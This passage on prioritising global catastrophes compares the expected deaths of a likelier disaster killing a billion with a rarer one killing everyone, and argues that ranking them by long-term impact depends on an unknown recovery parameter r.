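Immediate deaths count whatever the value of r. Suppose the more likely disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would kill a billion people. The expected loss is 100 million lives, even if the survivors were certain to recover. A 0.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 40 million. Someone concerned only with people alive today would therefore put the more likely disaster first without knowing r, but ranking the two by their effect on humanity's whole future would require a better estimate of r than anyone has.
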